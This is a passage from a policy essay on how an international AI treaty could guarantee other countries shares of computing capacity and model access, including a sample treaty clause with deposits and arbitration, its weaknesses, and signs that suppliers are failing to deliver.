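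Suppose suppliers promise computing capacity equivalent to 1,000 H100 chips and own the equivalent of 1 million. If their capacity doubles every year, they will own the equivalent of 32 million after five years, and the recipients' share will have fallen from 0.1 per cent to about 0.003 per cent. If the suppliers had instead promised 0.1 per cent of their capacity, the recipients would have the equivalent of 32,000 chips.

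A fixed amount of computing is enough for some users. A given AI capability takes less computing each year, so a clinic that only wants to keep reading X-rays would need less and less of its allotment. But a country that wants its companies to be able to compete abroad needs a share of the total.

For models, a treaty could promise access to "a model at least as capable, on tests chosen by the Agency, as the best model that the supplier sold to the public twelve months earlier". The delay gives the supplier a year to discover dangers and reduces what it gives up by sharing. A developer could weaken the entitlement by keeping its best models for internal use. The supplier would also be promising something that does not yet exist and may prove dangerous, so it should be able to remove an ability that the Agency judges too hazardous, or offer that ability only to approved users.

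### A model clause

This clause covers computing time, one of the easier benefits to measure. "The Agency" again means the treaty's inspectorate, and the numbers are illustrative.

> 1. Each year, the Supplier Parties shall provide the other Parties with computing time equal to 1 per cent of the AI computing capacity in the Supplier Parties' territory, or the minimum in Annex A if that is greater. Recipients may use it for any purpose that Annex B does not ban.
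> 2. Each Supplier Party shall provide the share set out in Annex A and shall not use export controls or sanctions to prevent delivery. It may obtain the computing time by contract, licence condition or purchase, and remains responsible if a company fails to deliver.
> 3. Each Supplier Party shall deposit the market price of its share with the Agency six months in advance. The Agency shall return the money on delivery. If delivery is 30 days late, the Agency shall use the money to buy replacement computing time.
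> 4. The Agency's Director shall decide each request within 30 days under the criteria in Annex C, and shall publish reasons for any refusal. The requesting Party may appeal to binding arbitration.
> 5. A Supplier Party may suspend a user immediately on evidence of a banned purpose. Access shall resume after 14 days unless the Director confirms the suspension.
> 6. The Parties shall review the annexes every year. The existing annexes apply until the Parties agree on changes.

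The deposit is the clause's main protection, but it may also be the hardest part for supplier states to accept. If those states had capacity equal to 20 million H100s, 1 per cent would be 200,000 chips running all year. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the deposits would total about $3.5 billion a year, slightly more than Guterres requested for his entire AI capacity plan. Legislatures would have to approve that money every year.

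Even a full deposit may not buy a replacement if the largest supplier refuses. A rich state could also accept losing its deposit to cut off a country it dislikes. Arbitrators could rule against that state, but they could not force it to switch the computers back on.

The 1 per cent commitment could be evaded, because companies could move data centres out of a supplier's territory and governments may not declare military ones, which would shrink the total it applies to. Dividing the computing time among recipients in Annex C could start a dispute as long as the one over pathogens. The Director may struggle to judge a suspension in 14 days if the evidence comes from secret intelligence. The clause provides no electricity, internet connections or trained staff, so the poorest members might be unable to use what they receive.

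### Signs that a promise is failing

Members usually have time to notice a failing promise before it collapses, if someone keeps and publishes the figures.

Unanswered requests are the simplest sign that the promise is not being kept. The Agency could publish how many requests have waited longer than 30 days, and for which benefits. A lack of requests is harder to interpret, because it may mean that members are content, as the fuel bank's supporters would argue, or that they have given up applying. To find out, the Agency would have to ask eligible laboratories and ministries why they had not applied.

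Refusals are worrying when they come without reasons, or with reasons that match none of the agreed criteria. If most of a supplier's refusals go to its political opponents, it is probably applying a condition that the treaty does not contain. Repeated requests for more paperwork can also block access without a formal refusal.

Late payments are easy to track. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty, regularly publishes a list of states that have paid in full, as in its *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025). The WHO's tobacco treaty, the FCTC, has a special process for parties that owe at least two full years of contributions, but two years would be far too late for a laboratory that depends on rented computers. The Agency should also publish the overdue amount as a share of the budget, because a list missing only one state looks healthy even if that state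 owes a fifth of the budget.

A supplier can also deliver on time but provide less than it promised, for example by offering old chips or computing time at hours when nobody wants it. The Agency could check for this each year by picking a member at random, requesting a day of computing time on its behalf without warning the supplier, and publishing how long the supplier took to provide it and whether a local laboratory could use it.
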